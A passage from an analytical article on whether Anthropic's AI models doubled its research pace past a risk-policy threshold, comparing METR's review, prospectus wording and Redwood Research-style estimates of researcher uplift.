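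By August, Anthropic's public risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

According to Brinsa, METR used one leading indicator in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close it was to the threshold.

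In its review of that report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Some of the relevant models weren't available to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and it didn't intend to release that model.

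Mowshowitz reports that in the autumn Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller ones. Adding more recent internal models raises the second figure to METR's 1.9.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, which requires a prospectus that warns investors about risks. In a version from early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

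Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's expectations for its research. The policy allows for this, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubled pace. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose a risk early, whereas announcing a dangerous level of capability in a system card may complicate a launch.

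Cotra goes further than the prospectus, concluding from METR's public findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. METR found that the pace of improvement had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. The second condition requires only that this attribution be plausible.

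The doubling may not have happened yet. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3, and the estimate with all developers' models is 1.4. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's is the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic. If progress in an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's measure would be about 1.6 by the policy's.

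These doubts are more about the timing of Anthropic's determination than its outcome. Under the policy's wording, Anthropic's own determination is enough, and its critics mostly think it came too late.

### From a doubled pace back to researcher uplift

A company that improves its models twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than that, unless it also gave them far more compute. Redwood Research's formula gives an estimate if one works backwards. If experiment compute is unchanged and better methods arrive m times as fast, then

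researcher uplift = m^(1/0.55)

For m = 2, the uplift is about 3.5. But this doubles only the pace at which better methods arrive. Redwood Research attributes a third of overall progress to larger training runs, so a doubling of overall progress requires

2/3 × m + 1/3 = 2

and therefore m = 2.5. The uplift is then about 5.3. People who quote 3.5 and 5.3 may agree completely about how research works and be talking about different doublings.

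Using a similar calculation, Cotra estimates that better methods would have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and compute are equally important, the uplift is the square of this multiple, or 4 to 9.

The table gives the uplift needed for different values of m and of the exponent on labour, including Redwood Research's alternatives of 0.3 and 0.7.

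| How much faster better methods arrive | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9 | 39 |

The difference between 0.55 and 0.5 explains little of the disagreement. A low exponent, which means researchers mostly wait for chips, changes the answer far more. Anthropic's April estimate implied an uplift of about 40, close to the bottom right of the table. The company may then have considered compute a much tighter limit than Redwood Research does, but it hasn't published the model behind its estimate.

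Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10 to account for easy ideas running out sooner. Growth in staff and compute used to keep progress steady despite this. But the company can't hire much faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Suppose better methods have arrived 2.5 times as fast for six months. Researchers have used up fifteen months' worth of ideas, nine more than they would have at the old pace. If each further improvement now takes 1.3 times as much research effort as it otherwise would, and labour has an exponent of 0.5, the uplift has to be 1.3² = 1.69 times as high, which raises an initial requirement of 6.25 to about 10.6. The 1.3 is made up, and Cotra describes the estimate of 10 as very uncertain. Redwood Research's 5.3 ignores this effect, so it applies only to the start of an acceleration.

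Tadepalli's objection, by contrast, lowers the uplift needed for an overall doubling. By Redwood Research's formula, the required uplift falls from 5.3 to 3.0 if Anthropic's researchers also have twice as much experiment compute.

All these calculations assume that AI caused a full doubling of the pace. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, a measured pace of 1.9 times implies an uplift of about 3.8, using Redwood Research's constants. The lower estimate of 1.4 times implies about 2.0, and a pace of 3 times, which would not have surprised METR, implies about 9. Kwa's figure of 2.83, derived from the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge, falls within this range, as does the median of about 4 in Anthropic's March poll of its staff.

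Anthropic's employees have since reported much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to the estimate of 10.

METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who votes for 12 may be thinking of tasks they would never have done by hand, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speed even on tasks they had chosen beforehand. The agreement with Cotra's figure also depends on experiment compute staying the same and ideas running out quickly. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and the supply of ideas isn't yet a problem, the uplift is closer to 4, and the staff who voted would be overestimating it about threefold.
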